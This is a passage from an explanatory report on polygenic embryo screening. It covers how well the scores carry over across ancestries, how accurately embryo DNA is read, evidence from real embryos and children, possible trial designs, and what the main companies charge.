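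For many traits, the effects themselves seem to be similar across ancestries, though they could differ, for instance if a variant matters only with a certain diet. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* describes a method that measures a score's predictive power separately in the African and European stretches of people's genomes. For 47 of 53 measured traits, the estimated correlation between effects in the two ancestries was 0.98. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, so the result is weaker evidence about people in very different environments.

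Alemu and colleagues estimated how much of the loss comes from frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. They calculated how much R² a score should keep if nothing else differed, and compared that with how much it actually kept:

share of loss explained = (1 − predicted share kept) / (1 − observed share kept)

In people of East Asian ancestry, the two causes alone would have left scores with about 79% of their R² on average, but the scores kept only 31%. The two causes therefore account for 21 of the 69 percentage points lost, or about 30%. When the share is calculated for each trait and then averaged, they explain 83% of the loss in African ancestry, 33% in East Asian and 25% in South Asian. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) had earlier estimated the share in African ancestry at 70% to 80% for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of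 the accuracy of polygenic scores*.

Most of the loss of accuracy in Asian groups therefore has some other cause. The trait may be less heritable in those groups, or some genetic effects may differ after all. Alemu and colleagues could not tell, because they had so few Asian participants that their estimates of heritability were very imprecise.

### From 17 traits to 245

The best-known comparison, as summarised by Alemu and colleagues, is a 2019 study in which Alicia Martin and colleagues tested scores for 17 body measurements and blood traits in the UK Biobank. R² was about 37% lower in people of South Asian ancestry than in Europeans, 50% lower in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower in people of African ancestry. Martin's team also ran GWASs on equal numbers of British and Japanese people. Each population's own GWAS generally predicted traits better in that population, which suggests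 that the training data are the problem.

People in different biobanks also differ in where they live and how researchers measured them. *Portability of 245 polygenic scores when derived from the UK Biobank* (2022), by Florian Privé and colleagues, avoided much of this problem by using a single biobank. The researchers trained scores for 245 traits on 391,124 people of UK ancestry, then tested the scores on other participants, who all lived in the United Kingdom and were grouped by genetic similarity and country of birth. The last column of the table applies the square-root rule to the group averages.

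| Ancestry group | R² kept | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 94% | 97% |
| Italian | 86% | 93% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 86% | 93% |
| Iranian | 72% | 85% |
| Indian | 65% | 80% |
| Chinese | 49% | 70% |
| Caribbean | 25% | 50% |
| Nigerian | 18% | 42% |

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line with genetic distance from the UK group, and two methods of building the scores gave nearly the same results. A few traits did not follow this pattern. A few variants with large effects dominate the score for bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, so it worked about equally well in every group except the Chinese one. The best score for lipoprotein(a), a blood fat linked to heart disease, had a correlation of about 0.75 with the trait in the UK group but no detectable correlation in the Nigerian group.

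### Accuracy inside a single label

Ancestry groups have no sharp boundaries. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data instead of assigning people to groups. They used principal component analysis, which places people with similar DNA close together on a set of axes. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on 36,778 patients in a Los Angeles biobank.

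The correlation between accuracy and genetic distance from the training data averaged −0.95. Accuracy also declined within ancestry groups. Among European Americans, it was 14% lower in the tenth furthest from the training data than in the nearest tenth. For height, the nearest tenth of Hispanic Americans had the same estimated accuracy as the furthest tenth of European Americans. About 6% of the patients fitted no ancestry group, and the scores' accuracy for height in these patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.21.

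These accuracies are calculated as the expected squared correlation between a person's score and true genetic value, assuming every variant has the same effect in everyone. Ding and colleagues call them an upper bound. The team also compared scores with measured heights in groups of people at similar distances, and accuracy fell with distance there too.

Genetic distance predicts a score's accuracy much less well for one person than for a group. *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well scores predicted individuals' traits in the UK Biobank. Accuracy was extremely noisy, and socioeconomic measures explained it about as well as genetic distance did. The two studies are compatible because distance can determine the average accuracy for a thousand people while the error for any one of them depends mostly on factors the score leaves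 out.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that some immune traits lost nearly all their accuracy at moderate genetic distances. For type 2 diabetes, the change in accuracy depended on the measure. As distance grew, the share of people flagged as high-risk who had the disease stayed about the same, but the score flagged a larger share of the people who had the disease.

The label "African ancestry" is an especially poor guide to how accurate a polygenic score will be. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* reports tests of scores in people from South Africa, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Accuracy differed as much between African ancestries from different regions as between continental groups outside Africa.

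### Cognition and education lose the most

Results for height and blood traits are a poor guide to how well intelligence scores carry over to other ancestries. Alemu and colleagues tested about 50 traits, including social and behavioural ones, in the UK Biobank. The last two rows of the table show their results for cognition and education converted into IQ points, starting from the 5.4 points that the formula gives for five embryos at Nucleus's stated accuracy.

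| | African | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² kept, average of all traits | 28% | 31% | 54% |
| R² kept, blood biomarkers | 36% | 62% | 65% |
| R² kept, cognition and education | 12% | 15% | 43% |
| Gain kept, cognition and education | 35% | 39% | 66% |
| IQ gain from five embryos | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The averages in the first row vary by a few points within the paper, but the low figures for cognition and education are fairly precise. Scores for psychiatric traits seemed to keep about 90% of their R² in people of African and South Asian ancestry, but the margins of error were so wide that the true share could be as low as 12% for South Asian ancestry and zero for African ancestry.

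Alemu and colleagues suggest that behavioural traits lose more accuracy because they depend more on culture and social circumstances. Family background and partner choice may also explain some of the loss for education. In the sibling studies, they accounted for part of the scores' accuracy in Europeans, and there is no reason to expect the same patterns in another population. If they explain much of the loss, direct genetic effects would carry over better than the table implies.

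The team tested this idea with scores from family-based GWASs, which isolate direct effects. For body mass index in people of African ancestry, the share of R² retained rose from 5% to 34%. No other trait showed a clear improvement after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. But family-based GWASs are small, and 19 of the 24 scores built from them had no measurable predictive power in people of African ancestry. It is still unknown how well the direct effects on cognition carry over between ancestries.

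### Newer methods and more diverse training data

A GWAS in another population can help even if it is much smaller than the European one. When two neighbouring variants always occur together in Europeans, a European GWAS cannot show which one has the effect, but an African GWAS can if they often occur apart in Africans. PRS-CSx, the multi-ancestry version of PRS-CS, uses these differences by analysing several GWASs together, each with its own table of correlations between variants. It assumes that a variant that has an effect in one population probably has one in the others, but allows the size of the effect to differ.

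Hoggart, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *BridgePRS leverages shared genetic effects across ancestries*, present a Bayesian method with the same aim. *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* uses a machine-learning technique that applies what a model has learned from plentiful European data to predictions for a group with little data. It reports better accuracy across ten traits.

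No single method predicts best for every trait. Momin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, trained seven methods on up to 258,792 white British people and tested them on other Europeans, South Asians and Africans in the UK Biobank. For height and body mass index, the best methods were PRS-CSx and GBLUP, which gives every variant a small effect. For cholesterol, which depends more on a few genes with large effects, the best were PolyPred, which is designed to identify causal variants, and PRSice, which uses clumping and thresholding. Keeping only variants whose estimated effects had the same direction in British and Japanese people could also improve accuracy. For body mass index, just 55% of variants met this condition, barely more than expected by chance, which shows how noisy most of the individual estimates are.

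More diverse training data has improved scores for some traits far more than for others. Wang, Namba and colleagues (2023) found in *Global Biobank analyses provide lessons for developing polygenic risk scores* that pooling larger and more varied biobanks improved disease scores, though accuracy still differed by disease, ancestry and biobank. In the study of African populations, the largest improvements were for haemoglobin and white blood cell counts. Both depend on variants that have large effects and are much more common in people of African ancestry, including some in a gene involved in sickle cell anaemia. Privé and colleagues had found almost no benefit from training on a mixture of ancestries in the UK Biobank, except for lipoprotein(a) in the Caribbean group.

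Rare variants could help in a similar way, since many occur mainly in one population. *Integrating common and rare variants improves polygenic risk prediction across diverse populations* describes scores that include rare variants. The researchers trained the scores on All of Us, an American biobank, and applied them to six traits in the UK Biobank.

Height is a good test of how much of the gap remains, because its GWAS is the largest, with 5.4 million people. In *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height*, Wang, Sofer and colleagues (2026) used this GWAS to build scores for 11,856 Latinos in four American cities. The best score explained 25.5% of the variation in height, against 37.1% in Europeans in the UK Biobank. By the square-root rule, a Latino couple with five embryos would gain about 2.5 centimetres instead of 3.0, or 83% as much. Among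 the 733 participants whose ancestry was mainly African, the score explained only 12.8%, for a gain of about 1.8 centimetres.

Training on everyone in the UK Biobank, including nearly 78,000 people outside the main European sample, made the height score less accurate for Latinos. It explained only 14.5% of the variation in their height, probably because height differences between ancestry groups had affected its weights. Few of the added participants can have had much Indigenous American ancestry, so they made the training data more diverse but not much more genetically similar to Latinos.

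Wang, Sofer and colleagues got a better result, 31.1%, by adding each person's position on the axes of genetic ancestry to the prediction. That improvement would do little for embryo selection, because one couple's embryos have nearly the same ancestry. Ancestry is more useful for predicting which of two strangers is taller, partly because it can reflect diet or poverty.

### What companies publish, and couples of mixed ancestry

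*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, Herasight's preprint on its intelligence score, CogPGT, reports that the score's correlation with cognitive ability among Black American children was 64% of its value among children of European ancestry. The published version gives 66%, with a margin of error from 52% to 80%. The expected gain from embryo selection is proportional to the correlation, so it is also 66% as large, while R², the square of the correlation, is 44% as large. Among Hispanic children, the correlation was 89% of its value among children of European ancestry. Among Asian American children it was 58%, but only 136 took part, and the true value could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

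The result for Black children is much better than the 35% of the gain that Alemu and colleagues' averages imply. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Many Black Americans have some European ancestry, and Ding and colleagues note that an average across African Americans overstates accuracy for those with the most African ancestry. The American children also took ten tests and grew up in one country, whereas many UK Biobank participants of African ancestry were born abroad. The choice of score may also matter, since the score Herasight built from public data kept only 51% of its correlation in the same children. All these figures seem to come from comparing children from different families, so they don't show how well CogPGT would rank Black siblings.

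Nucleus's figures for its Origin and Vitruvian scores are for people of European ancestry, so they do not apply to other couples. A company that knows how much accuracy a score loses in another ancestry can shrink the predicted differences between embryos accordingly. If a score keeps half its correlation, a predicted advantage of four IQ points becomes two.

For a couple of mixed ancestry, the score has to predict two sets of differences among the embryos, one from each parent. If one parent is European and the other Nigerian, the score will be more accurate for the differences that come from the European parent. If each parent contributes equally to the variation in the embryos' scores, the expected gain is the average of the gains for a European couple and a Nigerian couple. For IQ, the average of the table's 5.4 and 1.9 points is about 3.6 points.

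The same reasoning applies within one person's genome. A parent with both African and European ancestors has stretches of DNA from each, and the score will compare some stretches more accurately than others.

### Why average scores of populations cannot be compared

A score that predicts height within both Britain and Nigeria does not show which population is genetically taller. Its accuracy within a group depends only on how well it captures differences among the group's members. Adding five points to every Nigerian's score would not change the correlation between score and height among Nigerians, but it would change the difference between the two countries' average scores by five points. Testing the score within each population therefore cannot detect an error in the difference between them.

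Such errors are likely because tiny biases accumulate. Suppose that a height score has 10,000 independent variants, and that poor adjustment for ancestry in the GWAS has biased each weight by 0.01 mm in favour of the allele that is more common in population A. Suppose also that these alleles are ten percentage points more common in A than in B. Each person carries two copies, so the false difference between the averages is

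10,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 mm = 20 mm

Within either population, the same biases partly cancel out. If the alleles have frequencies near 50%, the biases add differences between people's predicted heights with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 mm. The score would still rank people within each population almost as well as it would without the biases, but it would wrongly predict that population A is two centimetres taller on average.

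Missing variants have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of 84 traits, and for 30 of them the measured trait changed in the opposite direction. Years of education rose very slightly with distance from the white British sample, while the education score fell. People further from the training data had fewer neutrophils but higher neutrophil scores, partly because the scores left out the Duffy-null variant. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* shows that researchers' choice of methods also affects how scores are distributed across the world's populations.

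Even perfect weights would not explain an observed difference between populations, because their environments differ too. A population with a higher average genetic score for height could still be shorter if its children had less to eat.

A report that places an embryo in the 90th percentile compares it with a reference population. If the couple's ancestry differs from that population's, the percentile can be wrong for all their embryos. This usually doesn't change how the embryos rank against each other, because the same error affects every embryo. The ranking is less reliable when a parent has mixed ancestry, because the embryos then differ slightly in how much DNA they inherit from each ancestral population, and a biased score could favour one of them for that reason alone.

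### How unequal accuracy affects stratification

The IQ figures allow a rough estimate of how much poor portability could add to inequality between ancestry groups. If a tenth of couples of European ancestry and a tenth of couples of African ancestry each chose the embryo with the highest intelligence score out of five, the average IQ of children in the first group would rise by 0.54 points and in the second by 0.19. Unequal accuracy alone would therefore create a gap of 0.35 points in one generation. The gap would be 0.18 points if the second group got the share of the gain that Herasight reports for Black Americans. Both estimates assume that every chosen embryo leads to a birth.

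Within the African-ancestry group, however, poor accuracy limits the inequality that selection could create. Selected children would have an average advantage of 1.9 points over unselected ones, compared with 5.4 points among Europeans. The scores could therefore do less to separate rich from poor in Nigeria than in Britain, even if wealthy parents in both countries used them equally. If better data made the scores equally accurate for everyone, the gap between ancestry groups in this example would disappear, but the advantage that rich Nigerian parents could buy would nearly triple.

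For diseases, a group with less accurate scores can still benefit more in absolute terms if the disease is more common in it. Herasight's diabetes score, for example, has an R² of 21%. In a European group with a hypothetical 10% risk of diabetes, choosing the embryo with the lowest predicted risk out of five would lower the risk by about 5.6 percentage points. If the score kept 65% of its R² in a South Asian group with a hypothetical 20% risk, the same choice would lower the risk by about 7.8 points. If both groups used screening equally, it would narrow the difference in their diabetes rates, even though the score is less accurate in the South Asian group.

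## Studies of real embryos and of children born after selection

The calculations of gains so far assume that the laboratory reads each embryo's DNA correctly and that a couple has several usable embryos. Studies of real embryos can test both assumptions, but they can't yet show whether selected children grow up healthier or more intelligent.

### Reading a genome from five cells

A biopsy of about five cells contains 20 to 50 picograms of DNA, according to Xia, Katz and colleagues in *The first clinical validation of whole-genome screening on standard trophectoderm biopsies*. Their laboratory at the company Orchid needs at least 250,000 picograms to prepare a sample for sequencing, so it has to copy the DNA thousands of times. If an embryo has one A and one G at some position and the copying misses the G, the embryo appears to have two As, and the score will count one A too many. Svetlana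 Yatsenko, a pathologist at Stanford University, calls the results "basically Russian roulette" in a Washington Post article by Dwoskin, Torbati and Tiku, *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*.

Most companies correct such errors with the parents' DNA. The software first sorts each parent's variants by which of the two copies of each chromosome they lie on (phasing). Ordinary sequencing reads short fragments, which rarely show whether two variants lie on the same copy, but the software can infer this from reference samples, from variants that several sibling embryos inherited together, or from much longer fragments read by other machines.

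The software then looks for the points where the embryo's DNA switches from one of a parent's copies to the other. The copies exchange segments at only a few dozen places when eggs and sperm form, so embryos inherit long unbroken stretches. Suppose 45 of 50 readings along a short stretch match the mother's first copy, and the other five, scattered among them, match her second. Ten switches so close together are very unlikely, so the software treats the five as copying errors and fills in the whole stretch from the mother's first copy.

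This approach cannot detect new mutations, which neither parent carries. It also works less well if the software has assigned some of a parent's variants to the wrong copy of a chromosome.

### How accurate the readings are

The best way to check an embryo's results is to compare them with DNA from the child it became. Kumar, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos*, reconstructed the genomes of 110 embryos from ten couples and had DNA from ten of the resulting children. Kumar and several colleagues work for MyOme, a genetic testing company. From day-5 biopsies, the team correctly reconstructed 99.0% to 99.4% of the positions used in polygenic scores. Accuracy was lower, at 97.2% to 99.1%, in cases that included day-3 biopsies, which provide less DNA.

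The squared correlation between the embryos' scores and the children's was 0.947. Embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated embryos do, so the same errors affect their ranking more. If the errors are random, the squared correlation within a family would be about 0.90, and the expected gain from selection would be about 5% smaller than with error-free scores.

Orchid sequences the copied DNA directly, without needing the parents' DNA. Xia and colleagues compared 25 biopsies with the rest of the embryos they came from and reported an accuracy of 99.99%. At the vast majority of the positions counted in that figure, the embryo has the usual DNA letter. The test missed about 1.9% of the roughly 3.3 million variants in each embryo, and 2.0% of the variants it reported were wrong.

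Yatsenko and Aleks Rajkovic, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, criticised Orchid for checking the results in its own laboratory. Yatsenko also accused the researchers of excluding results that didn't fit. The paper does exclude two embryos because Orchid's chromosome results disagreed with earlier clinical tests. Orchid told the Post that independent laboratories had verified the findings.

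In *Concordance of whole-genome amplified embryonic DNA with the subsequently born child* (Li, Giardina and colleagues, 2024), Orchid compared DNA from one embryo with DNA from the newborn's umbilical cord blood, which an outside laboratory sequenced. The two samples' risk scores for nine diseases differed by 2.4 percentile points on average and 6.4 at most. In 1,300 genes linked to serious disorders, the embryo test missed 46 of 1,422 variants and reported 11 that the child didn't have. The biopsy was unusually degraded, so other embryos might give better results.

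Yatsenko's criticism matters more for single-gene results than for polygenic scores. Random errors in thousands of small effects largely cancel out, whereas one missed variant can leave a serious disease undetected. A few scores, such as those for Alzheimer's disease and type 1 diabetes, depend heavily on particular variants, but Orchid correctly read all of those it checked.

Herasight's method starts from the routine chromosome test, which reads less than 1% of the positions in an embryo's genome, and fills in the rest using the parents' genomes. The preprint *ImputePGTA* reports an average error of 0.16 standard deviations in the scores and estimates that this uncertainty reduces the expected gain by 5% to 10%. The study included six children, but only two had been tested as embryos with this sparse sequencing, according to Herasight's *ImputePGTA*, a blog post about the work. Clinics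 had tested the other four on arrays, which give denser data and much smaller errors.

With five embryos, the best and second-best scores differ by about 0.47 standard deviations on average, so an error of 0.16 will sometimes put the wrong embryo first. This usually happens when the top two scores are nearly equal and the mistake makes little difference.

Genomic Prediction uses arrays and corrects errors with DNA from the parents and the other embryos. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* reports an accuracy of 99.6%, which it explains as getting the same clinical result when the same sample is tested twice. This measures consistency and would not reveal a systematic error that appeared in both tests.

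| Company | Compared with | Accuracy of DNA reading | Accuracy of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyOme | 10 born children | 99.0–99.4% of score positions correct (day 5) | Squared correlation 0.947 |
| Orchid | 1 born child | 96.8% of variants found in 1,300 genes | Average error 2.4 percentile points |
| Herasight, sparse data | 2 born children | Correlation 0.96 | Average error 0.16 standard deviations |
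| Genomic Prediction | The same sample, tested again | 99.6% | Not given |

All these figures come from companies that develop or sell genetic tests, or from people describing their methods. Even so, errors in reading embryos' DNA seem to matter less than weak prediction. These errors may reduce the gain from selection by 5% to 10%, whereas the British twin study found that scores for cognitive ability lose about half their predictive power within families.

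### A breast cancer score tested on sisters in Hunan

In a study from a fertility hospital in Hunan, China, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a polygenic score on adult sisters and then applied it to the embryos of several hundred couples. They declare no conflicts of interest in their paper, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*.

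The sister sample consisted of 74 women with breast cancer and 110 without it. None carried a known mutation in a breast cancer gene. Each unaffected sister was older than the affected one had been at diagnosis. Of three published scores, the 263-variant score adapted to East Asian women performed best, with an AUC of 0.60. The margin of error ran from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.68.

Wang and colleagues also report that women in the top 10% of scores had 4.07 times the odds of breast cancer (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it). This sounds far more impressive than an AUC of 0.60. Across all the scores, the odds ratio was 1.40, apparently for each standard deviation, because that would imply almost exactly the observed AUC:

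AUC = Φ(ln 1.40 / √2) = 0.59

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the odds rise steadily at this rate, women in the top tenth should have about 1.9 times the odds of everyone else.

The margin of error around 4.07 runs from 1.73 to 9.56, so it includes 1.9. The abstract gives 1.55 to 6.33, but that is the interval for the top 20%. A tenth of 184 women is about 18, and a few more or fewer cases among them would change the ratio greatly, so chance probably explains much of the high figure. The comparison is with all the other women in the sample, although the abstract suggests it is only with each woman's own sisters.

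### The score applied to 1,722 embryos

Between 2021 and 2024, the hospital tested embryos from 416 IVF cycles for single-gene diseases. In 55% of these cycles, at least three embryos were free of the mutation and suitable for transfer. For 310 cycles with 1,722 embryos, the researchers had complete data on both parents and could study the scores within families. They calculated the scores afterwards, so the scores did not influence which embryos the couples transferred.

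The median gap between the highest and lowest scores in a cycle was about 25 percentile points. The formula for siblings' scores predicts a gap of nearly 60 points for five embryos of average parents. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from cycles with few embryos, or from errors in filling in variants that the array had not measured.

Wang and colleagues then simulated choosing one embryo per cycle, either by the best appearance under the microscope or by the lowest breast cancer score. Appearance was not significantly related to the score. Among embryos free of the family's mutation, choosing by score rather than appearance lowered the average score percentile by 12 points. The difference fell to 10 points after the researchers also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes, which left fewer to choose from.

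The same change in an embryo's percentile rank can mean very different changes in risk, because scores are further apart at the extremes. At an odds ratio of 1.40 per standard deviation, moving from the 50th to the 40th percentile lowers the odds of breast cancer by about 8%, while moving from the 95th to the 85th lowers them by about 18%. For a daughter with a hypothetical lifetime risk of 10%, the 8% reduction in odds would lower the risk to 9.26%, so about 135 couples would have to choose daughters this way to prevent one case. Many of the embryos would be male and would benefit less, because breast cancer is rare in men.

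Even these risks are predictions, since the researchers did not follow any children. In most families, choosing by score also did not change the chosen embryo's broad category (the bottom fifth of scores, the top fifth or the range between). The parents' own scores limited what selection could achieve. When both parents were in the top fifth, 71% of their embryos were too, compared with 7% when at least one parent was in the bottom fifth.

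Single variants with large effects can matter much more than the polygenic score. In the 15 cycles involving *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, embryos with the family's mutation always had a higher predicted risk than their siblings without it. Kumar and colleagues describe a couple with 20 chromosomally normal embryos, 13 of which carried the mother's *BRCA1* mutation. Nine of the 14 embryos with below-average polygenic scores were carriers, so parents choosing by score alone could easily have picked a carrier.

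### How many usable embryos women have

The Hunan couples had unusually many embryos to choose from, and the same hospital's other patients had far fewer usable ones. Many couples who test embryos for a single-gene disease have no fertility problem. *IVF success rates in individuals accessing preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic conditions* covers a further 527 cycles at another centre.

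| Reason for testing | Cycles | Embryos tested per cycle | Usable embryos per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chromosome number (Hunan) | 4,382 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Rearranged chromosomes (Hunan) | 1,005 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Single-gene disease (Hunan) | 416 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Single-gene disease (other centre) | 527 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The other centre counted an embryo as usable only if it also had normal chromosomes, which may explain much of the difference between the last two rows. Its doctors transferred 513 embryos, and 230 (45%) led to a live birth. In the largest Hunan group, only 28% of cycles produced three or more usable embryos. The expected gains for five embryos therefore don't apply to a typical patient's single cycle.

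The share of embryos with abnormal chromosomes is much higher in older women. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy (PGT-A) in In-Vitro Fertilisation (IVF) Treatment* puts it at 30% to 50% in women under 35 and 80% from age 42. Out of five embryos tested, a woman under 35 could expect about three normal ones and a woman of 42 could expect one. In *AMH independently predicts aneuploidy but not live birth per transfer*, an analysis of 10,878 American cycles, 19% of cycles produced no normal embryo. The women in the cycles without a normal embryo were 40 on average, compared with 37 in the others.

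*ChromInst* found that 46% of embryos were chromosomally normal among patients who had them tested, but cites a figure of nearly 70% for younger women with a good prognosis. Couples can collect more embryos over several cycles.

Other tests may rule out most embryos before anyone looks at a polygenic score. Dwoskin and colleagues describe a San Francisco couple who both carried a variant that causes hearing loss. Of their 12 embryos, six were viable and only two were free of the variant. The couple used the polygenic scores as a "tiebreaker" between those two.

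### What is known about the children

NPR reported that dozens of selected children, possibly hundreds, have been born, a figure that comes from the companies themselves. ASRM reports that IVF births in the United States passed 100,000 in 2024, so even 500 selected children would equal about 0.5% of one year's IVF births. Orchid's first baby was born in late 2023, and the company declined to tell the Post how many had followed.

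The MyOme, Orchid and Herasight studies used DNA from 17 children to check the embryo DNA readings. According to Orchid's paper, the one child in its study was born healthy. None of the three studies examined whether choosing an embryo by its score improved a child's health.

Shateri (2026), in *Prenatal genomics and autism*, separates three questions that are often confused: whether a test detects a variant correctly, how much the variant changes the probability of a condition, and whether knowing about it improves anyone's life. For embryo scores, the comparisons with born children test whether variants are detected correctly, and sibling studies test how well the scores predict. Only studies that follow children born after selection could show whether embryo scoring improves lives.

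Some couples in MyOme's research programme received reports on their embryos' polygenic risks, with counselling before and after. MyOme then surveyed them on how well they understood the results. Todd Lencz, whose models of disease risk were discussed earlier, leads a federally funded research project on polygenic screening. Wang and colleagues call for long-term studies that begin with treatment and follow the children's health.

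### What a trial could measure, and when

In a randomised trial, clinics would assign couples by chance to have an embryo chosen by polygenic score or in the usual way, and then compare the children. For a disease, the number of children needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with selection. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For a measured trait, the number is 7.85 × 2 × SD² / (difference)². The table uses effects from the models and from the breast cancer example above, and assumes that height has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres within each sex.

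| Outcome | Assumed effect of selection | Children per group | Children's age at a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height | +3 cm | 85 | About 18 |
| Adult IQ | +3 points | 390 | About 18 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | About 40 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 20% to 14% | 610 | About 60 |
| Breast cancer, daughters only | 10% to 9.26% | 25,000 | About 70 |

A real trial would need more children, because many couples have only one or two usable embryos and some families would drop out over the decades. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many children. A diabetes trial that began now would report around 2090, long after the scores it tested had been replaced.

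Researchers could compare pregnancies, miscarriages and live births much sooner, within two or three years. This would show whether giving less weight to an embryo's appearance makes pregnancy less likely. They would have to count every couple from egg collection onwards, because per-transfer figures leave out couples who have no embryo to transfer. For this reason, chromosome testing appeared to raise the birth rate per transfer in *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A*, a review of 11 studies, although the rate per cycle was almost the same with testing (54.7%) as without it (54.0%).

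Children's height and weight could give an early indication of whether selection had worked. So could cognitive tests at nine or ten, since Herasight's intelligence score already predicts differences between siblings at that age. Type 1 diabetes can also appear early. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* describes a couple who sought screening because their son had developed it at three. But the disease is rare, so a trial would need many families, preferably with a history of it.

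A trial could also separate the effect of the embryo's genes from that of the parents' knowledge. One group of clinics could choose embryos by score without telling the parents, while another group told them. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, fears that parents who have paid for a clever or healthy child will blame the child for falling short. Researchers could begin to study parents' expectations in the child's first years of school, long before they could measure the child's intelligence as an adult.

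### The risks of IVF for couples who don't need it

Some couples undergo IVF only to produce embryos for screening, according to NPR. Without selection, they would not face the medical risks of IVF. The hormone injections can cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, in which the ovaries swell and fluid leaks into the abdomen, and collecting the eggs can cause bleeding or infection. Severe complications are uncommon, but couples who repeat the cycle in the hope of better scores face the risks again.

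*PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss* offers some evidence on IVF in people who can conceive without it. The study compared 71 patients who chose IVF with chromosome testing to 71 similar patients who tried to conceive naturally. Within 12 months of starting, 52% of the IVF group had had a live birth, compared with 82% of the other group. After two years the figure was 84.5% in both groups. The pregnancies that led to a birth began after a median of 8.6 months with IVF and 3.0 months without it. The IVF babies were born at about 38 weeks of pregnancy, compared with 39 for the others.

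The patients were not assigned at random, and all had a history of repeated miscarriage, which chromosome testing is meant to prevent. For couples without that history, IVF would have less benefit to offset the delay.

In the series of 527 IVF cycles, patients with a fertility problem were 48% less likely to become pregnant per transfer than those without one. Young, fertile couples who choose IVF to select embryos could therefore expect more usable embryos and fewer failed transfers than the average patient, and so a larger gain from the same polygenic score.

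## Prices, sales and clinic records: who can get embryo scores

Couples who want embryo scores have to pay for both the scores and the IVF that produces the embryos. Most of what is known about the cost comes from companies, news reports and clinics' price lists. These sources are fairly good evidence of what sellers charge, but much weaker evidence of who buys the scores.

### The four main sellers

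Genomic Prediction, based in New Jersey, has been selling scores the longest. It scores only health risks and also combines them into an overall health score. In 2025 it charged $3,250 for five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), a summary of an interview with Nucleus's founder, says that Genomic Prediction has tested over 120,000 couples. Most of them probably bought its chromosome tests, because the companies that spoke to NPR in 2026 said only hundreds of prospective parents had used polygenic scores.

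Orchid, in California, sequences the embryo's whole genome and reports chromosome errors, single-gene diseases and polygenic disease risks together. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026), published in September, gives its price as $2,500 per embryo. Orchid's *Patient Information* mentions only "premium pricing" and refers couples to a lender. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that by mid-2025 the company was in 100 American IVF clinics, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Its investors include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anne Wojcicki, a founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Orchid says it does not predict intelligence, but two people close to the company told Dwoskin and colleagues that its founder, Noor Siddiqui, had privately done so for some couples. Orchid declined to comment.

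Nucleus, in New York, screens embryos for the widest range of traits, including intelligence, height, eye colour and acne. Komando reported in November 2026 that Nucleus charged about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos. D'Agostino puts the price of the company's IVF and screening package at about $40,000. Nucleus has raised more than $32 million from investors such as Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture firm.

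Nucleus Genomics (2026) said in a press release that it had worked with 25 clinics by March. It also announced a joint venture with Indira IVF, India's largest IVF provider, which performs nearly 42,000 cycles a year. The service there will cover health risks but not other traits, to comply with Indian rules. In June, Nucleus claimed a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients (*Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network*, 2026). None of these figures shows how many people have paid for scores.

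Herasight scores embryos for diseases, intelligence, height, body mass index and longevity. At its launch in 2025 it claimed to have screened "hundreds of embryos", according to Futurism. Its price is the hardest to establish. NPR says that screening can cost as much as $50,000 but doesn't name the company that charges this, though the figure is often linked to Herasight. A November podcast about the company is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026).

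| Company | Latest reported price | Five embryos | Twenty embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | $3,250 for five (2025) | $3,250 | Not reported |
| Orchid | $2,500 per embryo (September 2026) | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Nucleus | About $6,000 for up to 20 (November 2026) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Herasight | Reports of $25,000 and $50,000 | Unclear | Unclear |

Couples who pay the same price can get different benefits depending on their ancestry. According to Herasight's own figures, reported by Astral Codex Ten, choosing among five embryos reduces the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one.

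### Genomic Prediction's lawsuit against Nucleus

Nucleus entered the embryo market in June 2025 as Genomic Prediction's partner. At that stage, Genomic Prediction did the embryo testing, according to Femtech Insider. Parents then uploaded the data to Nucleus, which added scores for intelligence and other traits.

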